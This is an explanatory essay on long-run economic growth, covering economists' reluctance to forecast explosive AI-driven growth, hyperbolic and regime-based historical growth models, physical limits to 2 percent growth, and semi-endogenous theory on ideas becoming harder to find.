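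Reputation may also keep economists quiet. Besiroglu thinks the profession dislikes quantitative prediction, since papers often show whether something will rise or fall without estimating by how much. The podcast's host adds that a specific prediction of explosive growth would sound like science fiction and could be publicly proved wrong. In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, a colleague of Cunningham's who blogs as joelbkr, urges economists to accept the risk that colleagues will think they are cranks. Becker claims to know tenured professors in leading departments who privately agree with him. If many people hide a view because they think their colleagues reject it, each person's silence helps keep the others silent, and a few people speaking up can lead many more to do the same.

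The July statement is roughly what that would look like. Better AI could also have produced the same result by changing what economists actually believed. Shulman and Besiroglu, who spoke when GPT-4 was the usual point of comparison, expected more capable systems to make economists take the subject more seriously. Acemoglu's reported change of view is consistent with that. He has called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", but Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.

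These accounts rest mainly on conversations, and Shulman and Besiroglu disagree with the economists whose psychology they are explaining. Some economists fully accept the hypothetical and still expect bottlenecks to limit growth, as Benjamin Jones did at the NBER conference. The diagnoses also don't explain why the possible slow decline in frontier growth has lately attracted less attention than AI, since economists can think about that decline without imagining any new technology.

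### When a short horizon makes sense

A central bank that concentrates on the next two years is doing its job, but someone who ignores compounding, or answers a question about future AI as if it concerned present AI, is making a mistake. Editors who want readers and politicians who want to be re-elected are harder to classify, because they may be acting sensibly for themselves while nobody takes responsibility for the distant future.

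Discounting makes this problem worse. Suppose a policy raises the growth rate permanently, and people value equal percentage gains in income equally. The gain in year t is proportional to t, and people today give it a weight of β^t, where β is again the weight on next year's well-being relative to this year's. The share of the total benefit that arrives in the first T years is then 1 − β^T (1 + T(1 − β)).

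| Years since growth rose | Share of benefit so far, β = 0.95 | Share of benefit so far, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 30 | 46 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 | 73 percent | 9 percent |

With the lower β, a president who raised growth on the first day in office would see about 2 percent of the benefit arrive during a four-year term. Even at that β, an extra half point of growth for 50 years is worth 9 percent of consumption, so discounting at ordinary rates doesn't justify neglecting long-run growth. But the politicians who would have to fund the policy and risk losing votes over it leave office before most of the benefit arrives.

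People may also care less about their descendants' incomes because they expect those descendants to be richer. If γ, the aversion to risk in Lucas's formula, is 2 rather than 1, an extra 1 percent of income is worth only a seventh as much to someone seven times as rich. This is a reasonable argument for putting present needs first, but it depends on growth continuing long enough to make descendants that much richer.

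A defender of the near-term focus can argue that attention is valuable when it improves a decision. Short-run forecasts inform decisions that people make every month, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Frontier growth has continued at about the same rate whether or not anyone discussed it, and nobody has a reliable way to raise it. If the rate does change, people can respond then. The defender can add that economists who stayed calm about earlier machines were right.

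Most of this is convincing, but the plan to respond later works only for some kinds of change. If growth fell from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, it could take 64 years to be confident that the trend had changed. If growth rose to 30 percent, everyone would notice quickly, but output would double in less than one presidential term. Anton Korinek argues in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of the July statement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time, which gave him a stake in the subject but doesn't affect the arithmetic. Waiting is a better plan for intermediate changes, such as a rise from 2 percent to 4 percent over several decades.

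Governments can also plan for more than one rate of growth, even if they don't know how to raise it. Suppose a government expects its debt to equal 100 percent of output in 30 years, based on annual growth of 2 percent. If growth turns out to be 1.5 percent, the same debt will equal 116 percent of output, before counting the lost tax revenue. Pension funds face similar risks and can plan for them in the same way.

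A break in growth does not have to be likely to be worth preparing for. Cunningham, whom Becker quotes, puts the chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years at more than 10 percent. He thinks economists should treat the possibility as urgently as they treated the Second World War or Covid. A sceptic who put the chance at only 2 percent could reject that comparison and still want some economists to work out the consequences. The first few researchers on a neglected question are also likely to contribute more than a few extra researchers working on next year's inflation. A modest shift of effort would be enough, so central banks, newspapers and most economists could keep concentrating on the near term.

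## Whether steady growth is the historical norm

Gross world product has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, but it must have grown far more slowly for most of history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. If it had grown at 3 percent a year all the way to 2019, it would still have been only $1.6 billion in about 1656.

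People disagree about how the growth rate rose from almost nothing to 3 percent. It may have sped up all along, jumped between a few eras, or changed just once in the last 10,000 years, at the Industrial Revolution. If it sped up all along, the steady growth of recent generations is a pause in a much older pattern, whereas a single change would suggest that steady growth may be how industrial economies behave.

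### Continuous acceleration

In the simplest case, growth follows the hyperbola described earlier, with a growth rate proportional to output. If Y is output and a is a constant, the growth rate is aY, and so

dY/dt = aY².

Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating gives 1/Y = a(T − t), where T is a date that depends on the starting point. Therefore

Y = 1 / (a(T − t)).

Output doubles whenever the time left before T halves.

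In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population. It reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were presumably joking about the date, but they had a serious reason to expect acceleration, because people copy each other's inventions and a larger population has more inventions to copy. Exponential growth doesn't require this contact, since if two isolated groups each grow by 1 percent a year, their total does too.

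The economist Michael Kremer built this idea into a model of growth. In the simplest version of Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, P people work a fixed amount of land with technology A, and produce

Y = A P^(1−ℓ),

where ℓ is land's share of output, which Kremer generously puts at a third. Income per person is A P^(−ℓ), so it falls as the land gets more crowded. Whenever better technology lifts income above subsistence, population grows until income is back where it started. For that to happen, population has to grow 1/ℓ times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if ℓ is a third.

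Technology in turn depends on population. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once. Technology therefore grows at a rate cP, where c measures how inventive each person is. Population then grows at a rate (c/ℓ)P, which gives the same hyperbola as before, with a equal to c/ℓ. A larger population produces more ideas, which allow the population to grow further. Since income per person stays at subsistence, total output follows the same curve.

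Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. If that relationship had held from 1960, when 3 billion people were alive, population would have become infinite around 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

A more inventive test uses the end of the last ice age. Rising seas around 10,000 BC separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from one another for more than 11,000 years. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology and the densest population by 1500. Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, then calculated results for the other regions.

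| Region | Land, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers, and Tasmanians lacked even those. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size had nothing to do with technology, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order.

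This is good evidence that isolation and small populations held technology back, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The model predicts that the Americas were less than a sixth as densely populated as they actually were, even by the low population estimate Kremer used. The regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the comparison can't be repeated with more continents.

### Roodman's model and its date

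Kremer's equation has no random events in it. David Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added them. In rough form, the growth rate in Roodman's model is

s Y^B + δ + a random shock,

where s is a constant, δ allows for things wearing out or being forgotten, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, average growth is constant. If B is 1, it is proportional to output, as in the hyperbola above. Any B greater than 0 can produce infinite output at a finite date. Shocks also carry forward, so a plague that delays the wheel by a thousand years delays everything that depends on the wheel.

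Roodman fits this model to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimates B at 0.55, which means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. In the model's projections from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

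Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible, but the model gives only a tiny probability of avoiding it. That probability means little because it assumes that the equation is exactly right, and the equation is visibly wrong in two places. Roodman refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. The recent figures are all low relative to the forecasts, and according to Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy, growth in the last 50 years has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The model's random shocks are independent, so they shouldn't produce runs of errors in the same direction.

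Recent growth is well below the rate the forecast implies. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate in year t on a path that reaches infinity in year T is 1/(B(T − t)). For B = 0.55 and T = 2047, that is 6.5 percent in 2019 and 8.7 percent in 2026, while actual world growth is a little over 3 percent. The forecast was therefore already failing when Roodman made it, and every ordinary year pushes the predicted date back. Ten years of 3 percent growth after 2019 would move it from 2047 to about 2053.

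The date also depends on which data the model uses. Other versions of the output series give 2041 or 2060, and population alone gives 2175. The model hardly works for income per person, because that was nearly flat for thousands of years and then shot up. When Roodman fits the model to it, income per person becomes infinite by 6600 BC in the typical simulation.

Roodman concludes that if growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, the economy is unstable and could rise or fall dramatically, though output won't be infinite in 2047. In one simulation that includes natural resources, the boom uses them up and output collapses. On this reading, explosive growth would be a continuation of history, but the reading doesn't show much about when to expect it.

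### Separate eras of growth

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the growth rate was roughly constant within each of a few long eras and rose sharply between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits two versions of this idea to world output since two million BC. In one, output is a sum of exponentials, and the fastest-growing one starts out tiny but eventually far exceeds the rest. In the other, which Hanson prefers, old and new ways of producing can complement each other, so a transition can be more gradual.

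| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, preferred version | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear name) | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's simplest explanation for why economies didn't grow at the industrial rate in 3000 BC is that a new growth mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. The mode can then exist on a small scale for a long time before it is visible in total output. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

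In the preferred version, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought such a transition could come within a century.

This is an extrapolation from two jumps. The growth of animal brains before humans, which Hanson includes as an earlier mode, adds some support, but brain size isn't economic output. The timing is even less reliable. If industry produced as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

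The preferred version also implies a rise in world growth that has not happened since 2000. It makes industry and the older economy equally important in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between their two rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, and still rising. The simple sum, with its 15-year doubling time, implies 4.7 percent, which is closer to the growth rate of the postwar boom than to the present rate.

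Still, Hanson's curves fit the past much better than a plain hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent, though a better fit is expected because they have more adjustable numbers. Separate eras also wouldn't rule out explosive growth. Roodman points out that a series of ever-faster modes, each shorter than the last, would also end in infinity. Even a single further jump could be more sudden than anything on the hyperbola.

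### A single transition

Both patterns depend on very weak figures for the distant past. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) reports that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The early output figures are even weaker, because Roodman calculates them by multiplying population by an assumed income per person, which is $400 a year in 10,000 BC.

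An error in a single population estimate could account for the apparent acceleration in growth. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so population growth averaged 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 and 0.061 percent afterwards. If the true population in the year 1 was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slowed instead. An error of that size is well within the 75 percent margin that Roodman takes from a standard database for that date.

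Garfinkel also doubts Kremer's main statistical test. Population growth was much higher in the twentieth century than before, so a regression will find that growth rises with population whether growth increased continuously or all at once. Kremer had anticipated some of this. Random errors in the population figures should make acceleration harder to find, and, after giving less weight to short and noisy periods, Kremer finds a significant relationship in samples ending at any date after 4000 BC. But Garfinkel's own fit to the data up to 1700 couldn't rule out a constant average growth rate. Archaeological estimates of population, mostly from radiocarbon dates, don't clearly show hyperbolic growth either.

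Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of new ideas in early farming societies, where much growth came from clearing land and from spreading existing crops and animals. If so, the feedback between population and ideas may not have driven growth for most of the period. Garfinkel concludes that there is "approximately nothing to suggest" that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend, and a one-off transition explains the evidence at least as well.

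Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano both replied in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether the growth rate is proportional to output, with B equal to 1. A B of 0.55 would fail that test, but output would still reach infinity in finite time. He also thought nobody can say which curve fits better without first stating how large and how independent the random errors are. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts.

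Christiano accepted that the figures for the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He argued that people should instead rely on what they already found plausible and on the better data on either side of that period. Growth rose gradually from 1500 to 2000, so a sequence of constant growth rates fits those centuries badly. He also noted that the belief in separate revolutions comes from historians' general impressions, which aren't evidence for sudden jumps if those impressions are unreliable.

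Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would also look gradual. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also boosted the Old World's population after 1500, and that boost had little to do with how large that population already was. This seems right, so the period with the best data cannot settle the argument.

Some acceleration is certain even without good early data. If the population had always grown at 0.037 percent a year, reaching 4 million in 10,000 BC, it would have been only two people in about 49,000 BC, but *Homo sapiens* first appeared some 150,000 years before that. Growth must therefore have been slower before farming than after it began. Probably nobody knows whether growth was speeding up during the farming era. Roodman found that raising or lowering the early figures barely moves the date of infinity, which stays between 2043 and 2050. But he moved them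 all in the same direction, so the check doesn't cover an error in the figure for one crucial date.

A single transition would remove the argument that explosive growth is already on trend, but it wouldn't show that growth can't change again, since it has changed at least once. Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* makes this point and adds that the theoretical case for explosive growth doesn't depend on the historical curve, although the case would be somewhat weaker without it. Davidson argues that anyone who distrusts all the detailed explanations should still give some probability to another increase, because 120 steady years are too few to rule one out.

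The record can also be read more pessimistically. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity goes from 100 to 102 this year and later from 200 to 202, growth has fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent with no loss of inventiveness. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better. (This is Callum Jones, a different economist from the two mentioned earlier.) On this view, percentage growth in productivity drifts towards zero unless the yearly amount steps up again.

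### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Kremer's coefficient implies that today's population of 8 billion should be growing by about 4 percent a year, but it is growing by around 1 percent. This gap is the simple model's largest failure, and Kremer's fuller version explains it.

Populations can grow only so fast, but the simple version assumes that they instantly catch up with technology. If land's share is a third and technology improves by 1 percent a year, population has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep income per person at subsistence, and world population has never grown that fast. Once technology improves fast enough, population falls behind and people start to get richer.

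At first, richer people had more surviving children, as in the old pattern, but at higher incomes the relationship reversed. This is the demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives. One reason economists give for the fall in births is that when wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time on children, especially women as their pay rises. Oded Galor, whose work Roodman summarises, thinks the main reason is that new technology raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Across the world, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

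Kremer's feedback loop therefore broke because more output no longer produced more people, though more people still produced more ideas and more ideas still raised output. In Kremer's fuller model, this was inevitable because accelerating growth raises incomes, which eventually ends the acceleration.

The explanation accounts for both the rise and the fall in population growth with one mechanism, but it explains less about income growth at the frontier. American income per person was already growing at about its modern rate after 1870, while world population growth kept rising for another century. If ideas were growing in proportion to the number of people, income growth should have sped up over that century. Roodman observes that economists have no explanation of steady growth as simple as their explanation of acceleration, and he thinks the steady period could prove to be a temporary deviation.

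Extending the hyperbola to 2047 assumes a feedback loop that hasn't worked properly for half a century. For growth to accelerate again, something would have to restore that loop. Births could do so only if richer societies went back to having more children, and many people now expect population to decline. Machines could also restore it, if people could use the extra output to build more of them and the machines could do the work that extra people once did.

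### How long 2 percent could last

Whatever growth was like in the past, 2 percent a year can't continue for very long by historical standards. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known version of this argument. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), asks what the world economy would look like after 8,200 more years of 2 percent growth, which is less time than has passed since people started farming:

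1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its current size. Dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Most of the galaxy would also be out of reach, because nothing can travel more than 8,200 light years in that time.

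The result hardly depends on the exact number of atoms. If there were a million times as many, 2 percent growth would reach the limit 700 years later. At 1 percent growth, the economy would take about twice as long to reach the same size as it would at 2 percent, and at 30 percent it would take about 620 years.

The natural reply is that economic output measures value, which can grow without using more matter. A better song, for example, needs no more atoms than a worse one. People might keep finding ways to improve life with the same materials or fewer.

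Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, accepts that this is possible and tries to show how strange it would be. Suppose, absurdly, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a whole year of such seconds. The total would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's output, and 2 percent growth would get there in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue at that rate, everything would have to become about 20 billion times better still over the next 1,200 years.

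This argument is persuasive if 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever people value, which is how Karnofsky defines it. Official statistics might behave differently, because statisticians compare each year's goods with those of a nearby year. They could go on recording 2 percent growth for thousands of years without anyone being able to say what the accumulated total meant. Karnofsky leaves that possibility aside and says he isn't offering a proof. But a trend that is only a couple of centuries old isn't enough reason to expect real gains of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years.

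Karnofsky sees three main ways the trend could end. Growth could fade as discoveries and resources run out. It could accelerate and reach the limits much sooner, in about 250 years if the economy doubled every year or about 20 if it doubled every month. Or a catastrophe could destroy so much that growth never recovers. Growth could also zigzag, with long declines leaving room for later booms.

The calculation doesn't show which of these is most likely. Nor does it show that anything unusual will happen soon, because another century of 2 percent growth would make people about seven times as rich and use up little more than 1 percent of the 8,200 years. Karnofsky expects some readers to respond, in effect, "call me in a few thousand years". That is a fair response from anyone planning for this century, because 2 percent growth could outlast everyone now alive even though the limits prevent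 it from continuing forever.

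## Ideas as the source of growth, and why they need ever more research

Physical limits would allow 2 percent growth to continue for thousands of years, but the usual theory of growth gives reason to doubt that the trend will last nearly that long. In that theory, people get richer because researchers and inventors find better ways of doing things, and each further percent of improvement takes more research than the one before.

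### Why ideas differ from machines

Firms that want to make a million office workers more productive with computers have to buy a million computers, but they need only one spreadsheet program. Code, like any idea, is nonrival, which means everyone can use it at once. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference between ideas and physical goods in 1990.

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains Romer's argument with a factory. Its owner can double output by building an identical factory on identical land, with the same machines and number of workers, without having to invent the product again. Doubling people and capital therefore doubles output even if ideas stay the same. If the owner also finds a design that makes each factory 10 percent more productive, output rises further, to 2.2 times its old level.

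Extra machines raise income per person much less than extra ideas do. In the equation Y = A K^α L^(1−α), output (Y) depends on the stock of ideas (A), machines (K) and workers (L). If α is one third, doubling the machines per worker raises output per worker by only 26 percent, while doubling A doubles it, however many workers there are. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person and the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person.

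As in Kremer's model, a larger world population is an advantage because it produces more ideas for everyone to use. Ideas cross borders, so this doesn't make populous countries richer than small ones. In Jones's example, Luxembourg grows through inventions from elsewhere as well as those of its own few researchers. The theory is about the combined research of all the countries that push the frontier forward.

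### How research becomes growth

Economists summarise the discovery of ideas in an idea production function:

g = α S^λ A^(−β).

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, and S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The constant α converts effort into progress and is unrelated to the α in the equation for output.

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is lower, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work. At 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by 68 percent.

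The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 2.4, a doubling of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve to 19 percent of its former level. Keeping growth steady would then require about nine times as much research effort, since 2^(2.4/0.75) is 9.2.

Growth can stay constant only if S^λ A^(−β) stays constant. If research effort grows at a rate n, then S^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. The two cancel out when λn = βg, so steady growth is

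g = λn/β.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by 1.25 percent a year if research effort grows by 4 percent a year, and by about 0.3 percent if research effort grows by 1 percent. If research effort stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the current growth of world research effort at less than 5 percent a year.

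Growth moves towards this steady rate whether it starts above or below it. When technology grows faster than λn/β, new ideas become harder to find more quickly than the growth in research can offset, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly than that, the growth in research more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

If the world suddenly doubled its number of researchers, and that number then kept growing by 4 percent a year as before, technology growth would jump from 1.25 to 2.1 percent. Half of that increase would be gone after about 16 years. Growth would eventually return to 1.25 percent, leaving technology 24 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have been. A one-off increase in research therefore raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and lasting growth requires research effort to keep growing.

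### Romer's version and Jones's objection

Romer's own model has a β of zero, so ideas never get harder to find. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth forever, and a country that permanently doubles its research permanently raises its growth rate.

Economists can test this version because research effort has grown so much. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003, so it doubled. With β at zero and λ at 1, productivity growth should have doubled too. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* summarises Charles Jones's 1995 objection that economic growth had not sped up over the century, even though population had risen greatly and the share of people in research had risen even faster.

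Jones's solution was to make β positive. The result is semi-endogenous growth, in which growth comes from people's research but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so long-run growth ultimately depends on population growth. A research subsidy can raise incomes but can't change their long-run growth rate.

Other theorists kept β at zero but applied it to each product separately. In their models, the variety of products grows with population, so each product keeps about the same number of researchers and improves at a constant rate while total research effort rises. This explains the economy-wide figures just as well as a positive β does, so telling the theories apart required data on individual products.

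### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity for individual products and for the whole economy. They defined it as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, which they usually calculated as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. If ideas are no harder to find than they used to be, research productivity should be constant.

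In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has, if anything, declined, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2010, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and in medicine, where they measured progress by deaths from diseases such as cancer and heart disease.

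Jones converts these results into values of β, which rank the cases in an unexpected order. The last column of the table follows from those values, with λ set to 1.

| Technology | β | Research effort needed for the same growth rate once the technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| American economy | about 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

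By this measure, ideas got harder to find more slowly in chips than in any of the other fields. Chip makers needed 18 times as many researchers because they achieved about 20 doublings, far more than crop yields have had, and each doubling raised the necessary effort by only about 15 percent.

These cases are strong evidence against the theory that research on each product stays equally productive over time. They are weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because researchers could move from exhausted fields to new ones. A country whose engineers found it ever harder to improve steam engines could still grow quickly if some of them switched to electric motors. Testing whether research has become less productive overall requires the economy-wide figure, which depends more than the others on a doubtful measure of research.

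### Disputes over the measurement

Official figures for research and development (R&D) miss a lot of innovation. Most measured R&D takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and the figures usually leave out the effort of starting a new kind of firm. If people did more of their inventing informally in the 1930s than they do now, research has grown less than it seems to have.

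Suppose that the official figures for the 1930s caught only a tenth of all research, and that the uncounted research has since tripled. Total research would then have grown fivefold instead of 23-fold, which would cut β from about 3 to about 1.5. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but 1 percent annual growth in research would sustain about 0.7 percent annual growth in technology instead of 0.3 percent.

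Total factor productivity is also a poor measure of ideas. Jones points out that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although the stock of ideas clearly didn't shrink. It more likely fell because workers and capital ended up in less productive firms. Growth per researcher can therefore fall even when researchers are as inventive as ever.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate the two by following the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of R&D had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship was fairly steady. But the average growth that remained after they controlled for patents had declined.

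The steady relationship between patents and growth counts against the objection that research looks more productive than it is because firms now patent smaller inventions. If they did, extra patents should have gone with less and less extra growth. The finding suggests that something other than a shortage of inventions is holding firms back. An essay in Asterisk proposes that ideas have become harder to sell.

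In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer a different explanation. They found that the returns to R&D in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, and concluded that innovations must also be going out of date faster as rivals overtake them. A firm's research can then pay well even though much of the gain comes at its competitors' expense and adds little to total output.

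None of this restores Romer's original prediction, because total research has still risen a great deal without raising growth. It does matter, though, for what more research could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, points out that if the only problem is that researchers achieve less than they used to, adding more of them should bring growth back. But more researchers would not remove an obstacle that comes after the invention. It is safer to treat β as a summary of everything that has made growth take more research, rather than as a law about how hard nature is to understand.

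### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Thomas Philippon found that productivity rises by similar amounts each year. His finding avoids the problem of counting researchers because it uses only productivity figures. If American total factor productivity was 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5 percent at first but only 1 percent after 60 years, so on this view there was no mysterious slowdown in American productivity.

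Philippon tested this by making forecasts at successive dates from the data available at the time. For the years after 1947, forecasts 20 years ahead were typically off by 7 percent of average productivity if they assumed productivity grows by constant amounts, and by 11 percent if they assumed it grows by constant percentages. Philippon then simulated 5,000 economies with exponential growth. Ten-year forecasts that assumed constant amounts were more accurate by as much as they had been in the real data in only 2 percent of the simulations, or 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow down.

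The later paper by Callum Jones, David López-Salido and Philippon extends the test to 23 countries. In 22 of them, assuming growth by constant amounts gave better ten-year forecasts. For the United States, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly amount more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. This increase helps reconcile their result with the long 2 percent trend, since a straight line followed by a much steeper one can look like an exponential curve over a long period. But neither formula could have predicted the increase, which limits the theory's use as a guide to the distant future.

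In the idea production function, a constant number of researchers adds the same amount to technology each year if β is 1. Philippon's result therefore implies a β of 1, well below Jones's 3, only if research effort has been constant. If effort grows at a rate n while the yearly additions stay the same, β has to be 1 + λn/g. With λ at 0.75, research growing by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent, β is 3.4. So if the R&D figures are right, ideas are getting harder to find even though the yearly additions are constant. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity.

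### Where past growth came from

American incomes have grown by 2 percent a year, while the workforce has grown by only about 1 percent. If long-run growth depends on population growth, and λ/β is one third, the value Charles Jones uses, population growth should have produced only a sixth of that 2 percent. Jones attributes the rest to changes that raised the level of income over several decades. The figures below are rough averages for the United States since the 1950s.

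| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of workers and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth, which adds researchers | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| More capital relative to output | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, a little less than one year per decade. Each extra year raises output per worker by 5 to 7 percent, so this added roughly half a percentage point to annual growth. The share of people in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent as more women took paid jobs. Falling discrimination also let more women and Black Americans into occupations that suited their talents. Jones puts the gain from this at 0.3 percentage points but considers the figure very uncertain, partly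 because other research suggests that manufacturing now allocates resources less efficiently than it used to.

These contributions leave 1 point for new ideas. If technology rises by a third of a percent for every 1 percent of extra research effort, then effort must have grown by 3 percent a year. The workforce grew by 1 percent, so the share of people in research must have grown by 2 percent. The split between population growth and the rising research share depends heavily on the assumed third. If it were a half, each would have supplied 0.5 points.

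More than 80 percent of past growth therefore came from changes that must eventually end. Years of schooling and the share of people working in research can't rise forever. Once every worker is in the most suitable job, moving people between jobs adds no more growth. Schooling has already levelled off. Since the 1990s, about 85 percent of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have completed a four-year degree.

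Better education can't substitute for a growing number of researchers. Twenty years of education may make someone twice as productive as an unskilled worker, but the same twenty years will give the next generation only the same advantage. For the quality of researchers to keep growing exponentially, children whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

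### The default forecast

When the temporary sources of growth run out, only population growth remains. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3 percent a year and take more than 200 years to double, instead of 35. A shrinking population would slow growth further, though machines that could do research might invalidate the forecast.

The theory doesn't predict when this will happen. Only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research, so the share could keep rising for a long time. Jones allows that the old trends could last another 50 or even 100 years. But there are already signs of a slowdown. Growth in research employment fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018 in the United States, and from 4.1 to 2.8 percent across the OECD countries. If those lower rates became permanent, long-run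 growth would eventually fall by about a third.

The slowdown almost disappears when China and Russia are included, with research employment in the whole group growing by 3.0 percent a year after 2003, compared with 3.2 percent before. Jones leaves open how much this helps, which depends on how many Chinese researchers are making new discoveries rather than helping China catch up.

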